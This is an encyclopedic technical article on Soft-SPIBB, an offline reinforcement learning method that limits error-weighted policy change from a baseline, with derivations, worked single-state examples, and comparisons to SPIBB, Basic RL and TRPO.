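# Soft-SPIBB: safe policy improvement with an error-weighted limit on policy change

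## Learning from a fixed dataset without doing worse than the policy that collected it

Soft-SPIBB (safe policy improvement with soft baseline bootstrapping) is a family of algorithms for offline reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to choose. In the offline form, it must learn only from a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes before it is put to use. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) introduced Soft-SPIBB in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*. The algorithms try to improve on the baseline, the policy that produced the record, while limiting how far the new policy may depart from it. The limit is tightest where the record holds little evidence. Nadjahi and colleagues also claimed a guarantee that, with high probability, the new policy would not perform far worse than the baseline. In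 *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed that this claim depends on an assumption that does not hold in general, and proved a corrected guarantee for a more restricted variant.

### States, actions and values

The theory models the environment as a finite Markov decision process, M* = (S, A, P*, R*, γ), where S is a finite set of states and A is a finite set of actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability P*(s′ | s, a) and gives a random reward with mean R*(s, a) and absolute value at most R_max. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The star marks the true environment, and the agent does not know P* or R*. A state and an action taken in it form a state-action pair, (s, a).

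A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing action a in state s. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from running the policy, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.95, a common setting in experiments on these algorithms, a reward fourteen steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

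Two functions summarise how good a policy is. The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Each determines the other:

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q^π(s, a)

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

The performance of a policy π in a process M, written ρ(π, M), is the value of the initial state under π. V_max is the largest magnitude a value can have. Since no reward exceeds R_max, V_max is at most R_max/(1 − γ), which is 20 times R_max at γ = 0.95.

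If P and R were known, policy iteration would find an optimal policy by alternating two steps until the policy stops changing. The evaluation step computes Q^π for the current policy. The improvement step then moves all probability in each state to the action with the highest Q^π. Soft-SPIBB and its predecessor both keep this loop but restrict the improvement step.

### The estimated model and its errors

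With P* and R* unknown, the obvious substitute is an estimate from the dataset. Let N(s, a) be the number of times the pair (s, a) occurs in it, and N(s, a, s′) the number of those occasions on which the next state was s′. The estimated model M̂ has the same states and actions, with

P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

and with R̂(s, a) equal to the average reward observed at the pair. Running policy iteration on M̂ as if it were the true environment is the simplest form of offline reinforcement learning. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, call it Basic RL and use it as a point of comparison.

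Basic RL has a systematic flaw, which *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) and *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) both explain using a single state. Suppose that one good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and appears in the dataset a thousand times, so its observed average is close to 0.6. Nine bad actions each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and appear once each. The chance that at least one of the nine gave a reward in the dataset is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 per cent. When that happens, the lucky action has an observed average of 1, and Basic RL prefers it to the good one. Even a million more observations of the good action would not help, because the error is in the estimates for the other nine. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that in some problems the loss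 from choosing the action with the best observed average does not vanish however large the dataset becomes.

Taking the maximum introduces bias even when each estimate is unbiased, because it tends to select estimates that are too high. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) describes this as a spurious correlation between the estimate and the choice, and notes that it gets worse when decisions extend over many steps, because good coverage of every state and action is then harder to get.

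Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, formalized the asymmetry between underestimating and overestimating a policy's value. They bounded the shortfall of the chosen policy by a sum of two terms. The first is small if there is at least one good policy whose value is not badly underestimated. The second is the largest overestimate over all policies, so one large overestimate is enough to make the bound large. They also argue, without a theorem, that practical problems will tend to be near this worst case, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data reveal little about most of the bad ones.

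Laroche and colleagues observed the effect in a small simulated grid with 25 states and four actions, where a move goes in the intended direction 75 per cent of the time. The baseline's performance was 0.4, and the best possible policy's was 0.6. Basic RL improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from very large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that some state-action pairs occur only once or twice in a large dataset, and Basic RL then bases its plan on what Laroche and colleagues call "chimaeras".

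### Safe policy improvement

Someone with a working policy may reasonably refuse to replace it on such evidence. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, consider a hospital or an investor with data from its current strategy and a manager who will not deploy an untested one without some assurance. They call a policy safe if its true performance is at least that of the baseline π_b, and they show that solving the estimated model does not guarantee a safe policy. Their bound on the resulting loss grows with the largest estimation error over all state-action pairs, so a single pair missing from the data makes the bound useless. Laroche and colleagues report that the bound would have been trivial in all of their own experiments.

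No algorithm can promise safety for every dataset, since any dataset may be misleading. The later work therefore aims at a weaker condition, and this is the sense that "safe policy improvement" has from here on:

Pr( ρ(π, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The margin ζ is the loss, relative to the baseline, that the user will tolerate, and δ is the maximum probability that the trained policy loses more than ζ. With δ = 0.05, this may happen on at most 5 per cent of the datasets the baseline could have generated. Lowering either number requires more data or a more cautious algorithm.

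The condition does not require improvement, since returning the baseline unchanged satisfies it. The algorithms therefore maximise performance in the estimated model with the condition as a constraint. Meeting the condition also does not make a policy safe in the everyday sense. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the guarantee only compares the new policy with a baseline that the user has assumed to be safe. If the baseline drives into walls, a new policy that does so just as often still meets the condition.

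SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB assume access to π_b(a | s), the probability that the baseline policy takes action a in state s. Some earlier methods needed only the baseline's performance. Laroche and colleagues consider access to the policy the more natural assumption for improving an existing system, such as a dialogue system hand-designed by experts or a controller trained in a simulator. Nadjahi and colleagues add that most offline datasets come from a previous system whose algorithm is usually still available. With this access, the algorithm can also fall back on the baseline where data are scarce. Galesloot and colleagues note that one can estimate the policy from the dataset when it is unavailable.

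A user has one dataset and deploys one policy, so good average performance over many datasets does not rule out a bad result. Experiments on these algorithms therefore report conditional value at risk (CVaR) beside the mean. The experimenter generates a dataset, trains a policy on it, computes that policy's true performance, and repeats this many times. The 1%-CVaR is the mean performance over the worst 1 per cent of runs. Laroche and colleagues used 100,000 runs, so their figure averages the 1,000 worst policies. In their grid experiment, a rival method called RaMDP, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions, tied for the best mean performance, but its 1%-CVaR on small datasets showed catastrophic runs that the mean had hidden. CVaR measures how bad the worst cases are, so it does not directly test the condition above, which limits how often a policy falls below the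 margin. Computing it also requires a simulator in which the true performance is available.

### SPIBB and the hard cutoff

Petrik and colleagues proposed choosing the policy with the largest improvement over the baseline in the worst environment compatible with the data. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, so an efficient exact algorithm is unlikely to exist. SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), developed by Laroche and colleagues between 2017 and 2019, gives up that optimum and uses a rule that needs hardly more computation than Basic RL. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) still count SPIBB among the most commonly used methods for the problem.

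The rule needs one number, the hard cutoff N∧. Pairs that occur fewer than N∧ times in the dataset are uncertain, and the improvement step may not treat them freely. Laroche and colleagues proposed two versions:

- Π_b-SPIBB copies the baseline at every uncertain pair, π(a | s) = π_b(a | s), and gives all the remaining probability in that state to the best of the well-sampled actions.
- Π_≤b-SPIBB forbids only increases at uncertain pairs, π(a | s) ≤ π_b(a | s), so the algorithm may take probability away from a rare action that looks bad.

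An example from Laroche and colleagues shows the difference in a single state with four actions, two of them uncertain. The last column, for Basic RL, is not in their original example.

| Action | Estimated Q | Data | Baseline | Π_b-SPIBB | Π_≤b-SPIBB | Basic RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | uncertain | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 2 | sufficient | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 3 | sufficient | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
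| a₄ | 4 | uncertain | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

Basic RL always chooses a₄, which has the highest estimated Q but too little data to support that estimate. Both SPIBB rules leave a₄ at the baseline's probability of 0.2 and move the probability of a₂ to a₃. They differ only in that Π_b-SPIBB must also keep the baseline's probability for a₁, even though a₁ has the lowest estimate. The average estimated Q in this state rises from 2.6 under the baseline to 3.0 under Π_b-SPIBB and 3.2 under Π_≤b-SPIBB. Basic RL would reach 4.0 if the estimate for a₄ were accurate.

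For Π_b-SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues proved a guarantee of the form given above, with a margin that depends on N∧. Their proof treats each well-sampled action, together with whatever the baseline then does at uncertain pairs, as one compound action. The dataset contains enough examples of each compound action, provided that the baseline itself collected the data. Π_≤b-SPIBB has no such proof, yet in most of their experiments it was both safer and better on average. This is probably because a sensible baseline already tends to choose better-than-average actions, and Π_≤b-SPIBB can exploit that tendency. When Laroche and colleagues collected the data with a uniformly random policy instead, Π_b-SPIBB did slightly better.

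N∧ is hard to choose. The theory requires such a large value for a useful margin that users normally tune N∧ instead, as Engelen and colleagues observe. Laroche and colleagues used values such as 10 and 20. A high cutoff leaves most of the baseline unchanged, while a low one brings back the errors of Basic RL.

Whatever the value of N∧, the rule divides state-action pairs into only two classes. With N∧ = 10, Π_b-SPIBB keeps the baseline's probability for a pair that occurs nine times. If the pair occurs ten times, the algorithm may give that action all the probability that is free to move in that state, or none. Yet the statistical error of an average shrinks as one over the square root of the count, so the tenth observation reduces it by only about 5 per cent. The rule also treats a pair with ten observations the same as one with ten thousand, although the error is about thirty times larger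 with ten. Nadjahi and colleagues set out to remove this limitation of SPIBB by permitting small changes at uncertain pairs as well.

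## 2018–2019: a budget on policy change, weighted by estimation error

Soft-SPIBB replaces the cutoff with a cost. The new policy may depart from the baseline at any state-action pair that occurs in the dataset, but a departure costs more where the estimates are less reliable, and the total cost in each state must stay within a fixed budget. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2018), in *Soft Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, a workshop paper, stated the rule as follows for every state s:

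Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ 2ε

The error function e(s, a) is a high-probability bound on the estimation error at a pair, and the user sets the budget through ε. In their 2019 paper, Nadjahi and colleagues dropped the 2:

Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε

Scholl and colleagues kept the 2019 form. For the same error function and ε, the 2018 form allows twice as much error-weighted policy change as the 2019 form. A policy is constrained if it satisfies the 2019 inequality in every state.

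### What the budget limits

The left-hand side measures the distance between the two policies, weighting each action's change in probability by its error. Since any probability one action gains must come from others, moving an amount m from action a to action b uses m · (e(s, a) + e(s, b)) of the budget. A poorly sampled action has a large error, so moving probability either to or from it uses more of the budget.

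Every state has the same budget, and unused budget does not transfer between states. In a state the baseline rarely visited, every action has a low count and a high error, so the policy stays close to the baseline.

Each improvement step of policy iteration looks for the policy with the highest average estimated Q within the budget, either exactly with a linear program or approximately with a faster greedy procedure. In every iteration, the budget limits the change from π_b, not from the previous iteration's policy.

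Multiplying the change by the error has a direct justification. Let Q̂(s, a) be the estimated action value of the baseline. The estimated gain from using π instead of π_b for one decision in state s is Σ_a Q̂(s, a) · (π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)). If each Q̂(s, a) is wrong by at most e(s, a) · V_max, then this estimated gain is wrong by at most

V_max · Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε · V_max

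The budget limits how wrong the estimated gain can be. A large change is acceptable if the data support it well, but even a small change may exceed the budget if they don't. The 2019 safety theorems were meant to extend this reasoning from one decision to a sequence of decisions.

### The two error functions

Nadjahi and colleagues used two error functions, one for action values and one for transition probabilities:

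e_Q(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) · log( 2|S||A| / δ ) )

e_P(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) · log( 2|S||A| · 2^|S| / δ ) )

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The claim for e_Q is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the baseline's estimated action value is within e_Q(s, a) · V_max of its true value at every state-action pair. The claim for e_P is that, with the same probability, the absolute differences between the estimated and true transition probabilities, summed over all next states, total at most e_P(s, a) at every pair. The error in the average reward is at most e_P(s, a) · R_max.

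Both formulas come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of N independent, bounded observations is likely to be from its expected value. Because the count is under the square root, a policy change uses half as much of the budget when there are four times as many observations. Reducing δ, the accepted probability of failure, has a smaller effect. In the grid with 25 states and four actions, going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.005 raises e_Q by only 13 per cent. The product |S||A| appears because the bound must hold for all state-action pairs at once, which leaves each pair only a small share of δ.

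The term 2^|S| appears only in e_P, because e_P bounds the error of a whole probability distribution, while e_Q bounds the error of a single number. The summed absolute error of an estimated distribution equals twice the largest error in the probability of any set of next states. A bound on the sum must therefore hold for all 2^|S| sets that |S| states can form. The logarithm of 2^|S| is |S| · log 2, so e_P grows roughly as the square root of the number of states. Nadjahi and colleagues trace the term to a 2003 theorem by Weissman and co-authors.

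The difference between the two functions grows with the number of states. With δ = 0.05, the grid has e_Q ≈ 4.1/√N and e_P ≈ 7.2/√N. With 1,000 states and four actions, e_Q rises only to 4.9/√N, but e_P rises to 37.6/√N. Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 in total, so e_P is uninformative until it falls below 2. That takes 13 observations of a pair in the grid and 353 in the larger environment.

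The 2022 paper by Scholl and colleagues has a misprint in its definition of e_P, which gives |A|^(2|A|) instead of |A| · 2^|S|. The bound they quote for Π_b-SPIBB a few pages earlier has the correct term.

The 2019 paper's proof of the tighter bound behind e_Q also has a gap. In the workshop paper, Nadjahi and colleagues stated this bound for the Monte Carlo estimate of an action value, which is the average of the returns observed after a state-action pair. The 2019 paper states it for the value computed from the estimated model but still proves it with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent observations. The model-based value is not such an average, because it also depends on the estimates at all later pairs, so the proof does not establish the bound for it.

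Neither the choice between e_P and e_Q nor the value of δ affects which policies the algorithm can produce. In a given environment, each error term is a constant divided by √N, so changing the term or δ has the same effect as rescaling ε. A user who tunes ε by experiment can therefore ignore the constant, which matters only for deriving a guarantee from a particular ε.

### The hard cutoff as a special case

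Π_b-SPIBB is a special case of the same constraint, with a cruder error function that is infinite at every pair below the cutoff N∧ and ε/2 at every other pair. Any change at a rare pair would exceed the budget, so the policy must copy the baseline there. The budget never restricts changes at the other pairs, because the absolute differences between two probability distributions sum to at most 2, and 2 · ε/2 = ε. The 2018 paper has the same result with an error of ε instead of ε/2, because its budget is 2ε.

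Π_≤b-SPIBB is not a special case of Soft-SPIBB, whose constraint counts increases and decreases in probability equally, because Π_≤b-SPIBB treats them differently at a rare state-action pair.

Because the errors shrink as 1/√N, an action observed even once has a finite error, and the policy may change its probability a little. The error is infinite for state-action pairs that never occur in the dataset, so Nadjahi and colleagues keep the baseline's probability at those pairs, as Π_b-SPIBB does, and apply their procedure to the rest.

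### One state worked through

The four-action state that Laroche and colleagues used to compare their two rules also shows how the budget works. They marked a₁ and a₄ as uncertain but gave no counts, so this example assumes counts of 4, 100, 25 and 16 for the four actions, which give the same classification with N∧ = 20. It uses 1/√N as the error, leaving out the constant because it only rescales the budget, and sets ε = 0.105.

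| Action | Estimated Q | Count | Error | Baseline | Best soft policy | Cost of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 2 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.030 |
| a₃ | 3 | 25 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| a₄ | 4 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.075 |

The best policy within the budget moves 0.3 of probability from a₂ to a₄. Each unit of probability moved this way raises the average estimated Q by 2 and uses 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 units of budget, a gain of 5.7 per unit of budget. Moving probability from a₁ to a₄ would raise the average by 3 per unit of probability, but it would use 0.75 units of budget because a₁ has only four observations, so the gain per unit of budget is 4.0. Moving it from a₂ to a₃ gains 3.3 per unit of budget. The whole budget of 0.105 therefore goes to the move from a₂ to a₄, which shifts 0.105/0.35 = 0.3 of probability.

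The average estimated Q in this state rises to 3.2, higher than with Π_b-SPIBB and the same as with Π_≤b-SPIBB. Measured with the same errors, the policies of Π_b-SPIBB and Π_≤b-SPIBB would use 0.12 and 0.19, both more than the budget of 0.105. The soft constraint permits the increase at a₄, which the cutoff forbids, but it can also forbid changes that the cutoff permits, such as moving all of a₂'s probability to a₃ based on 25 observations.

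The soft policy depends more on the estimate for a₄. If the other three estimates are correct, it beats the baseline as long as the true value of a₄ is above 2. It beats Π_b-SPIBB only if that value is above 3⅓, and Π_≤b-SPIBB only if it is above 4. Both SPIBB policies leave the probability of a₄ at 0.2, so their advantage over the baseline does not depend on that value.

Changing ε moves the policy between two extremes:

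| Budget ε | π(a₁), π(a₂), π(a₃), π(a₄) | Average estimated Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.035 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.105 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.14 | 0.1, 0, 0.3, 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 0.215 | 0, 0, 0.3, 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.35 or more | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4.0 |

At ε = 0 the policy copies the baseline. From ε = 0.35 upward, the budget no longer restricts the policy in this state, and the policy makes the same choice as Basic RL. Between these values, the probability of a₄ rises continuously, and each further unit of budget adds no more gain than the one before, because the most efficient moves come first.

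More data has a similar effect to a larger budget. If every count in this state were about eleven times as high, every error would fall to 30 per cent of its present size, and a budget of 0.105 would be enough to move all the probability to a₄. At a fixed ε, Soft-SPIBB therefore approaches Basic RL in well-sampled states, where Basic RL is least likely to go wrong.

### The first test of the budget

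In the workshop paper, Nadjahi and colleagues tested several values of ε in the 25-state grid that Laroche and colleagues had used. They ran each of four early versions of the algorithm more than 8,000 times, on datasets of 10 to 10,000 trajectories. They set δ = 1, so the error bounds gave no guarantee and ε was only a tuning parameter. The ε values are for the 2018 formulation; the equivalent values in the 2019 formulation are twice as large.

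- At ε = 0.05, with 10,000 trajectories, Soft-SPIBB scored at least 20 points above both the baseline and Π_b-SPIBB, on average and in the worst 1 per cent of runs. Reaching the goal was worth 100 points before discounting.
- At ε = 2, Soft-SPIBB was safe and gave the best results on small datasets. On larger ones, Π_b-SPIBB overtook the versions that took the estimated values at face value.
- At ε = 5, Soft-SPIBB was no longer safe, and its simplest version behaved like Basic RL.

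The large margin at ε = 0.05 is weak evidence against using a cutoff. Nadjahi and colleagues derived N∧ from ε in this comparison, which gave a cutoff above 23,500 observations, so Π_b-SPIBB copied the baseline everywhere. A user who tuned N∧ separately would have chosen a far lower value.

The reversal at ε = 2 occurred because the baseline in this test was close to optimal, so the actions it rarely took were mostly bad. As the dataset grew and the errors shrank, the budget allowed the algorithm to favour those actions when their estimates happened to be high. Two versions countered this by subtracting a multiple of the error from each estimated value before comparing actions. The better one trailed Π_b-SPIBB by less than one point over a narrow range of dataset sizes and outperformed it elsewhere. Nadjahi and colleagues expected the versions without this correction to outperform SPIBB where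 the baseline does not already favour the best actions.

### Why TRPO and PPO do not solve the same problem

Two widely used algorithms by Schulman and co-authors, trust region policy optimization (TRPO, 2015) and proximal policy optimization (PPO, 2017), already kept a new policy close to the old one. They improve a policy in many small steps and limit the size of each step. Nadjahi and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance but point out that Soft-SPIBB allows larger changes where more samples support them, and that TRPO and PPO were designed for online learning, where each new policy collects its own data.

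Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, give an exact form of the limit in TRPO. It is a relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) · log( π(a | s) / π′(a | s) )

Here π′ is the reference policy and μ(s, a) is how often the new policy visits the pair in the long run. The penalty does not include the count N(s, a). Maximising reward minus a multiple of this penalty gives a policy proportional to π′(a | s) · exp(η · A(s, a)), where the advantage A(s, a) is how much better the action is than the average in that state, and η sets the step size.

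In the four-action state, with the baseline as reference and η = 0.5, this rule raises the probability of a₄ from 0.2 to 0.36, whether the estimate for a₄ comes from one observation or ten thousand. With one observation of a₄, Soft-SPIBB with ε = 0.105 leaves that action's probability at 0.2 and moves 0.35 of probability from a₂ to a₃ instead. With ten thousand, it raises the probability of a₄ to about 0.75.

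Using such a limit offline requires choosing a reference policy. If the reference remains the baseline, the limit stays equally tight however much data there are, which Nadjahi and colleagues judge too conservative. If the reference is the policy from the last update, as in TRPO, each step is small but the steps add up. Repeating the update ten times in the four-action state raises the probability of a₄ to 99 per cent. Online, the agent would collect new data during those ten steps and learn whether a₄ warranted the increase, but offline each step relies on the same 16 observations.

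Offline, the exact version of TRPO ends at the policy of Basic RL. Neu and colleagues proved that it converges to the optimal policy of the process on which it runs, which offline is the estimated model. Nadjahi and colleagues support the same conclusion by citing *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019), whose general theory covers TRPO, possibly in a modified form, as a special case. Laroche and colleagues had already made the same objection to other methods that improve a policy in cautious steps. Soft-SPIBB avoids this drift toward the Basic RL policy because every iteration must stay within the same budget, measured from the same baseline.

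The convergence result assumes exact updates repeated indefinitely, so a user who stopped TRPO after a few steps would get a policy somewhere between the baseline and the Basic RL policy. The number of steps would act as the safety limit, again regardless of the counts. Nadjahi and colleagues did not test TRPO or PPO, so their judgement that a fixed reference is too conservative rests on the argument alone.

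## Computing the policy: the exact linear program and the greedy approximation

Nadjahi and colleagues published two versions of Soft-SPIBB in 2019, Exact-Soft-SPIBB and Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which share this policy iteration loop:

1. Compute the estimated model and the error e(s, a) of every pair from the dataset. These stay the same from then on.
2. Take the baseline as the current policy.
3. Evaluate the current policy in the estimated model, which gives an action value Q(s, a) for every pair.
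4. In each state, look for the probabilities π_new(a | s) that make Σ_a Q(s, a) · π_new(a | s) as large as possible within the budget.
5. Make π_new the current policy and return to step 3, until the action values stop changing.

Step 3 amounts to solving a system of linear equations, with one equation for each state-action pair. In the experiments, the loop ended when the square root of the summed squared changes in Q fell below 10⁻¹⁰, with no limit on the number of iterations.

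Because each state has its own budget, step 4 splits into one small problem per state, with one unknown probability per action. The two versions differ in how they solve these problems.

### Exact-Soft-SPIBB

The average of Q is linear in the unknown probabilities, and so is the requirement that they sum to 1. The budget is not, because it contains absolute values. One could replace it with a linear inequality for every combination of signs, but that takes 2^|A| inequalities. Exact-Soft-SPIBB instead adds one auxiliary variable z(s, a) per action and requires

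π_new(a | s) − π_b(a | s) ≤ z(s, a)

π_b(a | s) − π_new(a | s) ≤ z(s, a)

Σ_a e(s, a) · z(s, a) ≤ ε

The first two lines force z(s, a) to be at least the absolute change in probability. A larger z would only use more of the budget, so these inequalities permit exactly the same policies as the original constraint. With 20 actions there are 41 inequalities, whereas writing one for each combination of signs would require more than a million.

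The result is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are all linear. The permitted solutions form a region with flat faces and finitely many corners, and at least one corner attains the maximum. The simplex method moves from corner to corner along edges that raise the objective and stops when no edge does. It can take exponentially many steps in the worst case but is usually fast, and Nadjahi and colleagues found it fast enough for their experiments.

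Their published code uses a different solver, an interior-point method that approaches the maximum through the inside of the region. Scholl (2021) points out the difference in *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, the master's thesis that preceded the 2022 paper. In theory both solvers reach the same maximum, so the algorithm is unaffected.

Exact-Soft-SPIBB searches the same set of policies in every iteration, and that set always contains the current policy, so an improvement step cannot make the policy worse in the estimated model. Because each state's budget is independent of the others, the algorithm ends at the best constrained policy for that model.

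### Approx-Soft-SPIBB

Solving a linear program in every state at every iteration is slow. In the 2018 workshop paper, Nadjahi and colleagues proposed two faster rules. The simpler one, max-Q, moves the same fraction of every other action's probability to the action with the highest Q, and makes that fraction as large as the budget allows. They noted that a large error in the best action, or a single poorly sampled action among the others, keeps all the moves small, even when the budget would allow larger moves elsewhere.

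The other rule, sort-Q, handles the actions one at a time. It did better than max-Q in the grid test at ε = 2, both on average and in the worst 1 per cent of runs, and it became Approx-Soft-SPIBB in 2019. In each state it starts from the baseline's probabilities with a remaining budget of E = ε and goes through the actions from the lowest Q to the highest. For each action a⁻ in this order, Nadjahi and colleagues specify these steps:

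1. Limit the probability that a⁻ may lose to m⁻ = min( π_new(a⁻ | s), E / (2e(s, a⁻)) ).
2. Choose as recipient the action a⁺ with the largest value of (Q(s, a⁺) − Q(s, a⁻)) / e(s, a⁺), the gain in Q per unit of the recipient's error.
3. Move m⁺ = min( m⁻, E / (2e(s, a⁺)) ) from a⁻ to a⁺.
4. Subtract the cost, m⁺ · (e(s, a⁺) + e(s, a⁻)), from E.

The procedure ends when the budget runs out or only the action with the highest Q remains. Each of the two limits caps one action's use of the budget at E/2, so a move never uses more than the remaining budget.

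The resulting policy always satisfies the constraint, because the amounts subtracted from E add up to at least the policy's error-weighted distance from the baseline. The total can exceed that distance when an action first receives probability and later loses some of it, because the procedure counts both moves in full even though the net change is smaller.

### The greedy version on the four-action state

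The four-action state from the budget example had estimated Q values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, errors of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25, and a budget of 0.105. The greedy procedure makes three moves there:

| Action losing probability | Recipient | Probability moved | Cost | Budget left | Average estimated Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (baseline) | | | | 0.105 | 2.6 |
| a₁ | a₄ | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.030 | 2.9 |
| a₂ | a₄ | 0.06 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 3.02 |
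| a₃ | a₄ | 0.018 | 0.0081 | 0.0009 | 3.04 |

The final probabilities are 0, 0.34, 0.282 and 0.378, which give an average estimated Q of 3.04. The exact solution gives 3.2, and max-Q would give 3.02.

Most of the loss comes from the order of the moves. The procedure takes probability from a₁ first because a₁ has the lowest Q, regardless of how much of the budget this uses. Removing a₁ uses 0.075, or 71 per cent of the budget, and gains 0.3. Using the same amount to move probability from a₂ to a₄ would have gained 0.43. This is probably common, because small samples produce extreme averages, so the lowest estimate in a state will often belong to a rarely tried action.

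The limits on each move reduce the average a little further. In the second move, the error of a₄ limits the transfer to 0.06, although the remaining budget would allow 0.086. A limit of E / (e(s, a⁺) + e(s, a⁻)) would use the whole budget at that point and bring the average to 3.07. Scholl describes a version closer to the original Soft-SPIBB code, in which any probability that a⁻ may still lose goes to the next-best recipient. That version also moves a little probability from a₂ to a₃ and reaches an average of 3.05.

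How much the order and the limits matter depends on the budget:

| Budget ε | Exact | Greedy with the published limits | Greedy spending the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 2.80 | 2.75 | 2.74 |
| 0.105 | 3.20 | 3.04 | 3.07 |
| 0.215 | 3.70 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| 0.35 | 4.00 | 3.97 | 4.00 |

At ε = 0.215, the budget is large enough to remove both a₁ and a₂ completely, so the order no longer matters and the limits cause the entire gap. At ε = 0.035, the limits help slightly because they stop the procedure from using the whole budget on a₁.

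The greedy procedure can choose a poor recipient because the ratio in step 2 divides by the recipient's error alone, although the error of a⁻ also counts against the budget. Suppose that a₂ in this example had 400 observations instead of 100, which halves its error to 0.05. The ratio for moving probability from a₁ to a₂ is then 1/0.05 = 20, compared with 3/0.25 = 12 for a₄, so the procedure moves a₁'s probability to a₂, the second-worst action. Counting both errors, that move gains 1.8 per unit of budget, while a move to a₄ would gain 4.0. The extra data raise the exact solution from 3.2 to 3.3 but lower the greedy one from 3.04 to 2.94.

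A policy with a lower average under the estimates is not necessarily worse in the true environment. With the original counts, the greedy policy gives a₄ a probability of 0.378 and the exact policy gives it 0.5, so the greedy policy depends less on the 16 observations of a₄. If the other three estimates are correct, the greedy policy is better whenever the true value of a₄ is below about 2.7. However, it reduces the probability of a₁ to zero based on four observations, while the exact policy leaves that probability unchanged.

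### Cycling and the acceptance test

The greedy procedure can also fail to converge. It restarts from the baseline in every iteration, and its moves depend on how the current estimates rank the actions, so it may no longer find the previous iteration's policy even if that policy is within the budget. Nadjahi and colleagues warn that it can then alternate between two or more policies forever.

In the four-action state, a small change in the estimated Q can make the algorithm replace a better policy with a worse one. Suppose that the estimate for a₁ is 2.1 in one iteration, just above the 2 of a₂. The procedure takes probability from a₂ first, which uses less of the limit on policy change, and leaves a₁ with a probability of 0.07. After evaluating this policy, the algorithm lowers the estimate for a₁ to 1.9. The procedure now starts with a₁ and produces the policy from the first table. Under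 the new estimates, this policy has an average Q of 3.04, while the previous policy has 3.19. If adopting the worse policy raised the estimate for a₁ above 2 again, the algorithm would return to the earlier policy and repeat the sequence.

To prevent this, Approx-Soft-SPIBB compares the new probabilities in each state with the current ones and keeps whichever give the higher average under the current Q. The policy's estimated value then cannot fall in any state between iterations, so the algorithm cannot return to a policy of lower value, and the final policy performs at least as well as the baseline in the estimated model. In a tie, the 2018 procedure keeps the current probabilities, while the 2019 text accepts the new ones. This does not affect convergence, because switching between policies of equal value leaves Q unchanged, and the loop stops when Q stops changing. Scholl's listing of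 the procedure omits the comparison, so an implementation based on it would need to add it.

The test ensures that the algorithm converges, but not necessarily to the best constrained policy. The greedy procedure may miss a better policy in every iteration, and the test only compares two policies, so it cannot find the one that was missed.

### Stopping after one improvement

Nadjahi and colleagues also define 1-step versions of both algorithms, which stop after the first improvement step. These versions serve a theoretical purpose, because one of the two guarantees claimed in 2019 requires an advantageous policy. A policy is advantageous if its average action value in every state is at least as high as the baseline's, using the action values estimated for the baseline.

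Scholl, unlike the 2019 paper, explains why only the 1-step versions are sure to meet this requirement. In the first iteration, the current policy is the baseline, so the improvement step uses the baseline's action values, and the new policy cannot score below the baseline on them. The second iteration uses the action values of the first improved policy, and a policy that scores higher on those values does not necessarily score higher on the baseline's.

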